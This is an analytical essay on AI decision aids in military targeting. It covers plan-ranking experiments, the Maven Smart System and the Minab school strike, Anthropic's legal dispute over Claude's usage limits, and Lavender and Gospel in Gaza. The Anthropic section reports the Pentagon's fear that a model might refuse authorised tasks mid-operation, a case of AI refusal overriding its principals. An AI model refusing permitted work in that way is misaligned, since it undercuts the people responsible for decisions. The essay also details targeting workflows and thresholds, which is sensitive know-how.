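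None of the accounts shows that a tool learned from its operators during a trial. Raft, a software company, comes closest, claiming that its StarSage tool "adapted algorithms in real time based on operator feedback". This could mean that the software changed itself, or that Raft's engineers changed it after listening to the crew. The second seems more likely, because Henley also describes operators refining tools "in real time" and means that they talked to developers.

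If so, the operators' corrections had to go through a programmer. That is easy when the programmer is sitting beside them, but it would be much slower in a real headquarters, whose networks are classified. Breaking Defense reports that certifying new software for those networks might take months, which is why the sprints used unclassified imitations.

The planners' attitudes to the software changed within days. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen told Henley that she was sceptical at first, but came to trust the system more after finding that some of its plans were "about 80% solutions", imperfect but a good foundation. Planners who start from a machine's draft, as she described, have no earlier answer of their own to compare it with, unlike the cadets, who committed to an answer before they saw any advice.

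Starting from a machine's options can also widen a planner's thinking. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of the RC-135, a reconnaissance aircraft. DASH-2 made him consider that a satellite might do the job without putting an aircraft in danger. But he also said that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems, so he may be least able to check the suggestions that help him most, the ones he would never have thought of himself.

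### Three hundred plans for one problem

The software produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in one hour, or 300 for each problem. If a battle manager spent 30 seconds on each solution, reading the set for one problem would take two and a half hours, and reading all 20 sets would take 50 hours. The 30 seconds is an assumption, and is probably too short if the reader has to notice that a sensor will not work in that day's weather.

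If the crew has to keep up with the 20 problems in the hour, it has three minutes for each, enough to read six plans out of 300, or 2 per cent. It will read the top six on the list.

It may not be hard to find a workable plan among them. Even if only 70 per cent of the plans are valid and the ranking doesn't help, the chance that all six are unsound is 0.3⁶, less than one in a thousand. But this assumes that the errors are independent, and the DASH-2 example suggests that many had the same cause. Six similar plans at the top of a list could therefore all fail together.

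Choosing between workable plans is a larger problem. As with a long list of target nominations, a commander may reject any of the six plans she sees, but she can't choose the one ranked 40th if she never sees it. The rule that ranks or discards plans therefore partly determines the outcome, and whoever wrote it has part of the effective authority, although the commander signs the order.

Air Force officials describe the human's role in two ways. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosts the experiments, told SIGNAL Media that a human will always be the final decision-maker. Ohlund said in the same article that with a human on the loop, the computer makes all the recommendations and does the "triaging, prioritizing and sequencing", and the human will then "just make some final decisions". Finney's statement is about formal authority, but under the arrangement Ohlund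 describes, the computer could make most of the choices before the human has anything to decide.

A battle manager may also sit between the software and the commander. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that an Air Force battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation, but should prepare the options for the general, as a good staff officer would. He wants computers to do that work and to present the right commander with a "menu of decisions". The general would then choose among the options that the battle manager passed on from the top of the software's list.

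Staff officers have always filtered what a general sees. A staff that writes three plans in 16 minutes leaves out many other possible plans, and by that standard a ranked list of 300 is an improvement. But a general can ask a staff officer what he rejected and why, and she may know from experience that he relies too much on bombers. She can question software's choices in the same way only if the software keeps the rejected plans and someone can explain the ranking.

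Chaining tools makes this more difficult. If each of the three tools in a chain like MASH had a 90 per cent chance of keeping the option the commander would have preferred, and their errors were independent, that option would survive all three about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). Nobody could tell from the final list alone which tool had dropped it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's battle management programmes, argues for narrow tasks because people can still sense what the result should look like and check it. Checking each tool's list separately would preserve some of that advantage.

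### Criteria and dissimilar plans

A commander can recover some of this authority by setting the ranking criteria before the software runs. In this invented example, each plan has marks out of ten on three criteria, one of which counts for 60 per cent of the score and the other two for 20 per cent each.

| Plan | Speed | Safety of crews | Missiles saved | Score if speed counts most | Score if safety counts most |
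| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fighters, direct route | 9 | 4 | 5 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Missiles from a ship | 7 | 10 | 2 | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| Bomber, long route | 5 | 9 | 6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |

Changing the weights moves the fighters from first to last, although the facts about the plans stay the same. On a list of 300, a similar change could move a plan so far down that nobody would see it. A commander should decide how much danger to crews is acceptable in return for speed, and she makes that judgement badly if she leaves it to a default in the code.

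According to Ohlund, the tools in DASH-2 ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent. But a commander normally states her intent in words, and somebody has to turn "strike quickly without undue risk" into weights for speed and risk. The winning company in DASH-3 may have chosen some of those weights itself when it translated the narratives for its software. A commander could check the translation by ranking a few familiar plans herself and comparing her ranking with the software's.

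Setting the weights does not stop the list from filling up with near-copies. If 40 of the 300 plans send fighters by the direct route and differ only in altitude or take-off time, they may take all six places that the crew has time to read. The commander can ask for dissimilar plans instead. The software would show the highest-scoring plan first and then choose each later one by the largest value of

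score − λ × similarity to the closest plan already chosen,

where similarity runs from 0 to 1 and λ sets how strongly the rule penalises repetition. Say that speed counts most and λ is 2. A near-copy of the fighter plan with a score of 7.1 and a similarity of 0.9 is worth 5.3. The ship's missiles, with a score of 6.6 and a similarity of 0.2, are worth 6.2 and take second place. Somebody still has to define similarity. A definition based on routes would treat two infrared weapons approaching from opposite directions as different plans, although the same cloud would defeat both.

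A staff could check what the rule discards by reading a random sample of 20 rejected plans after the operation. At 30 seconds each, this would take ten minutes. If the commander would have wanted to see one in ten of the rejected plans, the sample would have an 88 per cent chance of containing at least one of those.

All of this takes time, but the software also saves time. People in DASH-2 needed 16 minutes to write their plans. Someone who spent those 16 minutes reading the machine's plans instead could read about 32. Sochia's team in MASH used the time the software saved to complete four or five more taskings.

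## The Maven Smart System, from corps exercises to the Iran war

According to Colonel Ohlund, none of the six DASH-3 tools was ready for operational use. The US armed forces, however, now rely on the Maven Smart System for planning and targeting. This decision aid combines data from many sensors, highlights possible targets and passes strike requests through the chain of command. US Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East, used it to prepare the attacks that opened the war with Iran on 28 February 2026.

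Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work started the project behind the Maven Smart System in 2017 and put a Marine intelligence officer, Colonel Drew Cukor, in charge. The Army first assigned an intelligence brigade to the project, but Cukor wanted to connect intelligence with the units that fire. He found a partner in the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters in North Carolina that deploys at short notice in a crisis. In 2020 the corps began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers use the software to find practice targets and, in the later stages, fire live rounds at them. Probasco (2024) reconstructs this history in *Building the Tech Coalition* from interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors. She and her colleagues also watched the soldiers and developers at work in June 2023.

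### One target, from image to damage assessment

Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer in the corps, described the process in 2023 in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. Suppose a satellite photographs a towed gun beside a road. Image-detection models, which the corps calls Broad Area Surveillance – Targeting (BAS-T), search the picture and mark the gun. The mark appears on a map layer in Maven that the whole staff can see at the same time, and an imagery analyst accepts or rejects it.

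The staff then compares the gun with three documents that the commander approved earlier: a list of the targets most worth attacking, standards for selecting targets, and guidance on how to attack each kind of target. If the gun qualifies, it goes to Target Workbench, the part of Maven where the staff puts nominations in order and sends them to a firing unit. In January 2023 the corps tested these links over a long distance. It sent targets from one headquarters cell to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired on them, and to a B-52 bomber, which dropped live bombs in North Carolina.

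Before Maven, soldiers also matched munitions to targets by hand, according to Probasco. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that by 2026 the system could recommend weapons and assemble strike packages. Lawyers and commanders review the proposal, a crew fires, and analysts then study new images and store their damage assessment in Maven.

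The last column of this table is partly inference, because published accounts do not describe every user's screen.

| Step | Who can alter it | Who would see the alteration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor data and target records | Agencies that collect images and keep intelligence databases | Only people whose systems connect to the altered record |
| Detection | Developers, who change the models; soldiers, who select models or switch them off | Staff who work with the detections, but perhaps not a commander who sees only the resulting list |
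| Vetting | Imagery analysts, who accept or reject each detection | Other staff who use the same map layer |
| Nomination | The commander, who approves the priorities; staff, who apply them | Users of Target Workbench |
| Weapon pairing | Staff, who can choose a different weapon | The reviewers and the firing unit |
| Legal and command review | Lawyers, who can object; commanders, who can refuse | The staff who prepared the request |
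| Strike | The commander, who can call it off; the crew, who can report a problem | The headquarters |
| Damage assessment | Analysts, who record the result | Anybody who later opens the record |

Maven restricts data and adapts its display to each user's role and security clearance. This protects secrets and lets allies take part, but two people reviewing the same nomination may see different evidence. A commander could approve a target without knowing that an analyst had hesitated over it, or that soldiers had switched off the model that would have marked a better one. She has the most influence over the target list when she approves the priorities, before any target appears on it.

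### How soldiers and developers changed the system

The corps and its contractors worked in 90-day cycles. Developers changed the software, soldiers tried it in an exercise, and the problems that came up shaped the goals for the next cycle. Because the contracts were flexible, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, the artillery officer who led the work, could set goals instead of fixed requirements. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps in the early years, judged progress by how efficiently the corps handled targets, not by whether developers had delivered a planned feature.

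At least 21 companies took part, sometimes competing on the same task, and the contractor that managed them could add or drop companies. Engineers from Palantir, the software company that built most of Maven's interface and workflow, sat beside soldiers during exercises and accompanied them on deployments abroad. They taught people to use the system and noted what frustrated users.

Probasco gives two examples of soldiers overruling the software. In one, they noticed that a detection algorithm performed worse as the weather changed. The algorithm still worked, but the soldiers reported the problem to the developers, who improved it for different conditions. In the other, operators disabled algorithms after noticing that their accuracy had dropped. These soldiers had effective authority over the detection step because they could recognise poor results and act on them. Probasco gives no figures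 for either case, so we don't know how long the soldiers used the weaker detections before noticing.

The soldiers' attitudes changed too. One dismissed the early system with an obscenity and said it didn't work. Probasco writes that experience overcame such opinions, which later matured into "justified skepticism" of particular algorithms. This is a better outcome than automation bias or algorithm aversion, though the evidence comes from interviews with people who were proud of the project. The corps' deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, was less generous and gave Maven a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

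Maven also changed what the corps did by giving the staffs that coordinate artillery easy access to satellite images, which they had lacked. Gunners could then look for targets themselves instead of hearing about them from others. According to C4ISRNET, Cogbill said in 2024 that, after years of adjustments, the corps could complete a "target pass" in under a minute. A target pass means sending a target digitally to the unit that will shoot, so the minute does not necessarily include the time people need to decide whether to shoot.

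Kurilla later took command of US Central Command and, according to Cogbill, introduced elements of Maven there. Kurilla could bring the corps' working habits with him, but the officers who joined him in Florida had not necessarily spent several years watching the algorithms fail in exercises.

### Could 20 people match 2,000?

In the best-known claim about Maven, Probasco writes that the corps, with roughly 20 people, matched what many people consider the most efficient time-critical targeting cell in American military history. That cell served in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the war that began in 2003, and had more than 2,000 people.

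Probasco cites no test results and no source for either number, and she does not define the performance that the corps matched, which could be targets per hour or minutes per target. Neither measure would show how many targets were correct, and a cell can always go faster by checking less. She also explains that her subject is how the military developed Maven, not the details of the system, so the brief can't serve as a test report.

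The two numbers may not count the same kinds of people either. The Iraq figure of more than 2,000 is high for a single cell and may include people who supported it from elsewhere. The 20 appear to leave out Maven's developers, the engineers on call and the agencies that supply the satellite images. If 180 such people did work that the Iraq figure includes, the comparable figure for the corps is 200, and the saving falls from a hundredfold to a still remarkable tenfold.

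Conditions also differed. The cell in Iraq dealt with an enemy who was trying to hide, in an area with civilians and moving friendly troops, while the corps demonstrated its ability in exercises against practice targets it had set out itself. Later versions of the claim omit this context. A summary on the website of Probasco's research centre, CSET, beside *The Maven Smart System and the Future of Military AI* (2024), states that the corps can target as efficiently as the best recent unit with "two thousand fewer servicemembers". Maven very probably saves a great deal of labour, since it replaces searching images and retyping messages, but we cannot determine how much from this comparison.

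Army leaders hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. One person working alone would have 3.6 seconds for each. If 20 people divided the work evenly, one person could spend 72 seconds on each decision, or an analyst, a targeting officer and a lawyer could spend 24 seconds each. That may be enough time to dismiss a shadow that a model has mislabeled as a radar, but it is not enough to find out what a building is used for now.

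### Do users' corrections train Maven?

According to the Field Artillery Association article, analysts' acceptances and rejections help refine the image-detection models by showing where they were right and wrong. After a June 2023 exercise in which the organisers deliberately swamped analysts with thousands of detections, the Army Research Lab and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) collected the results to improve future models. The article describes improvement from one model to the next but does not establish that a model learned while soldiers were using it.

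Published accounts cover only image detection. They do not show whether an approved nomination, a decision to strike or a damage assessment becomes a training example, or whether anyone checks the labels first. They also do not show whether military users' corrections are used to train Claude, a language model that later became part of Maven.

In a hypothetical example, an aid produces 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers catch half of the errors and approve everything else.

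| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct nominations | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Wrong nominations | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

If developers train the next version on the approved nominations as examples of real targets, 50 of the 950 examples, or 5.3 per cent, will be falsely labelled. If they also measure the aid's accuracy by its approval rate, they will report 95 per cent when the true figure is 90.

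The damage from the false labels depends on what the errors have in common. Fifty unrelated mistakes may largely cancel out. But suppose all 100 wrong nominations are former military buildings that civilians now use. Half of the reviewers' labels for such buildings are then false. If the developers discard the rejections and keep only the approvals, all of the remaining labels for these buildings are false, and the model learns to classify them as targets.

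The approval rate can rise while the checking gets worse. If the reviewers trust the next version more and catch only 40 of its 100 errors, they approve 960 nominations. The apparent accuracy rises to 96 per cent, but the number of false labels they approve also rises, to 60.

An audit could find this with little work. An auditor who rechecked a random 100 of the 950 approved nominations would expect to find about five false labels and would almost certainly find at least one. But they would find none if they used the same out-of-date database as the reviewers.

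### Maven in the Iran war

Maven used detection models before it used language models. The corps was exercising with the detection models in 2023, two years before the Pentagon began using Claude. By the time of the Iran war, Maven combined both kinds of model. Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that Maven was running Claude when it helped to generate and prioritise targets during the war.

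GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) cites Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson as reporting that more than 179 data feeds flow into Maven. By her figures, the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, including Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards, or about one every 17 seconds.

These figures describe how many targets the system can handle, and most of those targets may never be attacked. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. What counts as "processing" is also unclear. Adding a summary to an existing file is a much smaller task than establishing that a building is a headquarters, and the system could summarize five times as many files without identifying any more headquarters.

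Manson also describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little information about why the machine had flagged them. Lieutenant Nguyen also changed her mind in the DASH experiments, but she could read the plans she was accepting.

The targeter's story is one person's experience, and the GZERO account does not place it in the Iran war. It also doesn't say how many of the targets were wrong, or what other checks came between his click and a strike. To an outsider, his approvals would have looked the same as Major Hale's. If the later reviewers assumed that he had looked into each target, his clicks would have made them more confident in targets he had not checked.

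The military says that commanders make the decisions. Gupta reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who now heads Central Command, has said people will always have the last word on what US forces attack. Nothing in the reporting contradicts him, but his statement concerns the end of the process. Manson argues that the earlier steps now move so fast that they are becoming harder to verify or cross-check. Witnesses also warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio (2026), *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

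Summers also points out that speed does not settle whether a lawful strike should go ahead. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force could strike a target lawfully, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike may still turn a neutral country against the coalition or make local people unwilling to help it. Software that prepares the target list in minutes gives these advisers more cases to consider but no more time. Summers wants allied governments to agree which judgements stay with people, and to use the same technology to improve oversight as well as speed.

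### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in July that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

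The Pentagon has not released its investigation. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg article published in the Los Angeles Times. Its reporters interviewed officials directly involved in the internal investigation, who spoke anonymously and said they could share only part of what they knew. What follows about the causes comes from those officials unless another source is named.

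The error was much older than the war. American intelligence had identified the site years earlier as a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images suggest that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the military base, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings on the ground. One intelligence analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

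In February 2026 planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The naval arm of the Revolutionary Guard was high on Central Command's list. Somebody entered the Minab site, still classified as a Guard facility, into Maven with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier conflicts staffs had taken hours to prepare such lists. With Maven, Central Command did much of that work in several minutes.

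Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to the officials, who called this an overreliance on AI. It is unclear why the personnel expected this. A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

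Both accounts could be accurate. The staff may have relied on the software to check the age of the record, and the company may never have promised that it would. In that case nobody was checking, although everyone could reasonably believe that somebody was. This differs from the automation bias in the West Point experiment, where the cadets could compare the advice with a picture of the aircraft. Here people seem to have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound.

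The officials also pointed to staff cuts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the units that work to prevent civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners had decided not to involve them. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were not required, and it is uncertain whether one would have identified the school.

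Maven's part is easier to describe at some points than at others:

| Question | State of the evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Did Maven's software first identify the site as military? | No report establishes this. The false classification was already in the intelligence records. |
| Did the site pass through Maven? | Yes, according to officials involved in the investigation. |
| Did Maven recommend it for the first day? | The officials say that it emerged among the recommended targets, but have not explained how the software and the planners shared the ranking. |
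| Did Claude handle this target? | Unknown. Press reports place Claude in Maven during the campaign, not in this decision. |
| Did software decide to strike? | No report supports this. People reviewed and approved the target. |
| Did a reviewer look at a recent image of the site? | Unknown. |

Gupta cites a former senior defence official who told the Washington Post not to assume that Maven had nominated the school, because the site had probably been on American target lists for years. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) also concludes that AI was part of a wider human process working with a critical error.

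A staff without Maven might also have struck the school, because the false record would still have existed and they might have copied it from paper just as faithfully. A slower process would have left more time for somebody to look at the playground. But the administration had ordered an overwhelming attack, and the officials say that this order shortened the time for finalising targets. Anyone who blames the software for the haste has to separate its effect from the deadline's. Central Command could have used the hours that Maven saved to recheck its targets, but from the officials' account, it seems to have used them for a larger and faster attack.

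The analyst of 2019 knew enough to prevent the strike but had no working way to reach the people who decided on it. Maven took in more than 150 kinds of data, according to Bloomberg, but the analyst's note was not among them. The commander had the right to refuse the target but, as far as we know, had no sign that anything was wrong with it. The people who maintained the databases could most easily have gotten the analyst's information to the commander, but they never connected the databases.

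Palantir has since built a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. It may well help, but it can only compare the records it has access to. It could also make the staff's earlier assumption more tempting.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a harsher judgement in September 2026, finding that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target and that this "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that two American strikes, at Minab and Lamerd, were war crimes. Its report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply.

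Officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's own report had been nearly complete for months. In mid-October 2026, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Hegseth intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest, though they had made no final decision on timing. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. Members of both houses of Congress had added provisions to draft legislation to obtain the report.

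### Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude

While Central Command was preparing for the war, the Pentagon was arguing with Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, about what the military could use the model for. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks. According to its court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, then insisted in September 2025 that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

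The department rejected the two exceptions. On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Claude was still part of Maven when the war began the next day.

As reported, neither limit prohibited what the military was doing with Maven. A ban on autonomous warfare does not cover a process in which people approve each strike, however quickly. The two sides were arguing over uses beyond those known from Iran, and an Anthropic victory would not by itself have changed how Central Command chose its targets.

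In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in two courts. The courts reached opposite results because the laws are worded differently. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) compares the two.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
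| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | Set the designation aside, 27 August 2026 | Upheld the designation by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

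The California court found that a company enforcing its contract in good faith was not an adversary engaged in sabotage or subversion, and that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic had no bad motive, but held that section 4713 does not require one. It reasoned that Anthropic had manipulated the product by training Claude not to perform certain tasks. The majority also found no causal connection between the designation and Anthropic's public advocacy of AI safety.

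On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing mainly that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November, the administration urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

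The designation under section 4713 therefore stood in late November 2026. It lets the Pentagon remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but does not bar Anthropic's products from the federal government as a whole.

### Can a supplier limit a lawful commander?

The Pentagon's case starts from command authority, which belongs to commanders rather than companies. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the appeals court's majority, which wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing functions the department considered authorised and necessary. If a commander plans around a tool and it refuses a task in the middle of an operation, someone outside the chain of command has taken some of the commander's effective authority.

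Anthropic argues that it stated its limits openly and offered a product on those terms. Gupta notes that the company considers present models not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. On this view, the limit describes what the product can safely do, like a manufacturer's warning. The department remained free to buy from another company. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, argued that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, given the words around it in the statute. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that honestly enforced a restriction the government disliked.

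National Law Review makes a similar objection from the contractors' side. A company that can push software updates, or cut off a customer who has not paid, can also alter or deny a service. If that power is enough to make a company a supply chain risk, a great many ordinary suppliers qualify.

Every weapon and tool limits a commander in ways she didn't choose. A missile has a maximum range, and nobody thinks its maker has taken over her authority by setting it. But she can look up the range, and the maker can't shorten it after delivery. A limit trained into a language model is harder to predict because it depends on how the model interprets each request, and a later version may interpret the same request differently. The Pentagon's worry is strongest if a supplier can change a model already running on a classified network, and much weaker if the military decides when to install a new version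 and tests it first.

A supplier's limit restricts the use of one product but does not change the commander's legal powers. When there is no substitute for the product, however, the limit in practice constrains the commander almost as much as a reduction in those powers would. The argument over Anthropic's limits was so bitter partly because the military had come to depend on the company's model.

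### Why replacing Claude was slow

In March 2026, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from the department's systems within 180 days. Gupta reports that Pentagon users resisted and estimated that recertifying systems without Claude could take 12 to 18 months. The deadline passed around the beginning of September, and reports of the appeals court's ruling later that month still described the removal as continuing.

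Part of the delay comes from security rules, which require approval before a new model can run on classified networks. The rest comes from how people had built their work around Claude. Maven contained prompts and workflows made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A prompt that makes one model summarise an intelligence file correctly may make another leave out the date, so engineers have to test each workflow again with the replacement. Users had learned which of Claude's answers needed checking, and they will have to learn this again because a new model will make different mistakes.

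The government's reasoning in court suggests the same entanglement. To defend a complete ban, it had to show that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The judges accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over a system-by-system review of Claude's uses, which would have brought delay, expense and uncertainty. An organisation that used the model in only a few known places could have done such a review quickly.

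The 18th Airborne Corps had avoided this problem with its detection algorithms by keeping several suppliers on the same task, replacing them regularly and letting soldiers switch off an algorithm that performed badly. Claude was the first model of its kind used in classified work, and no competitor was already running beside it. Contractors are affected too, because it is unclear whether the ban covers a company's accounting software or a tool that contains Claude. National Law Review expects that some will remove all Anthropic products to be safe.

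## Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) built their own targeting software, so they had no dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation, reports that leaders of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, considered hiring a company such as Palantir but decided against it. The argument over Israel's software is about how officers used it in Gaza after 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel.

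According to IEMed (2025), Gospel and Lavender are decision aids that help staff prepare target profiles, Gospel for fixed objects such as buildings and Lavender for people.

The IDF openly acknowledge Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew. In an official account updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) write that it combines data from separate sources and suggests objects that may be linked to an armed group. They first used it in an operation in 2021. One algorithm searched satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for buried rockets. A former officer told The Washington Post that such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and the new machine produced 100 a day.

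Lavender is more controversial because it reportedly estimates whether a person is a militant. The two aids may overlap, since the Post describes Gospel as an umbrella system that takes in estimates from other algorithms.

### From labelled examples to a list of names

Six Israeli intelligence officers anonymously described the Lavender software in *Lavender* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. They said the army gave the software data about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that it then searched for similar characteristics in the rest of the population and rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. The Post's sources said a person's score could rise if he shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed his phone number or address, or appeared in Hamas files.

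The computer scientist Rainer Rehak calls this method positive-unlabelled learning in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, a 2026 interview about a paper he wrote with the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock. Developers have a list of people they believe to be militants and a much larger group whose status they don't know. They have no list of confirmed civilians, so the results depend heavily on whom they list as militants.

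A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A rescue worker might telephone dozens of colleagues and police officers after every air strike. If the developers had labelled some of those colleagues as militants, his calls would raise the score Lavender gives him, even if the software worked as they intended.

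A score becomes a list only when somebody chooses a threshold. The following numbers are invented.

| Lowest score on the list | People listed | Militants | Civilians | Share who are civilians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |
| 80 | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| 70 | 40,000 | 28,000 | 12,000 | 30% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 adds 20,000 people, half of them civilians. An officer who tested the list at 80 and still quotes its 10 per cent error rate at 70 greatly understates the error rate among the added names.

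A commander can lower the threshold without mentioning a score. If he wants 40,000 names instead of 20,000, his staff have to lower it to 70. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that on days without enough targets, superiors shouted for more and "we attacked at a lower threshold". When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to list police and civil defence workers.

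Commanders also decide what makes a building a target. +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory*, published in November 2023 and based on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, describes a category called "power targets", which includes residential towers and public buildings. A source from earlier operations said that his superiors had asked for high-rises in which half a floor could be attributed to Hamas. By the IDF's count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were power targets. The air force's chief of staff said that all the attacks had a legitimate military target. If half a floor is enough to make a tower a target, software that finds such links quickly will flag many towers.

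### Disputed accounts of Lavender and its reviewers

The three main accounts disagree as follows. The middle column combines the IDF's official account with its April 2024 reply to the Guardian.

| | Officers interviewed by +972 | IDF | People interviewed by the Post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What Lavender does | Rates people as suspected militants | Organises and cross-references existing intelligence in a database | Scores how likely a person is to belong to an armed group |
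| How staff review a name | For junior suspects, about 20 seconds to check that the target is male | An analyst examines the case independently, and an authorised intelligence officer approves it | Vetting recommendations from both aids takes three minutes to five hours, but at times staff only had to confirm that the target was male |
| Other evidence required | None for junior suspects | Always some, because neither aid may be the sole basis for a target | Two pieces of human intelligence, cut to one at the start of the war; soldiers sometimes used none |

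The IDF's weakest denial is about the scores. They told the Guardian that they use no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But +972 Magazine obtained footage and slides of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He did not name Lavender, so the lecture does not prove that Lavender works this way, but his description is hard to reconcile with a denial that covers every system the IDF use. In their official account, the IDF still call Lavender a database but do not repeat the sentence about prediction.

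The IDF mostly describe what their regulations require for review, while the anonymous sources describe what people did. Both descriptions can be true if officers broke the rules or superiors relaxed them. One of the Post's sources said the army halved the checking at the beginning of the war, which he thought acceptable, and then "sometimes cut all the work".

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that early reports of reviewers having only seconds were probably incorrect, and cite the Post's investigation. They are right that the review times it found, from three minutes to five hours, contradict any claim that every review took 20 seconds. But the same investigation supports the most troubling part of +972's report, that staff at times checked only the target's sex. B. was also describing only one stage of the process, and someone still had to estimate the harm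 to civilians afterwards.

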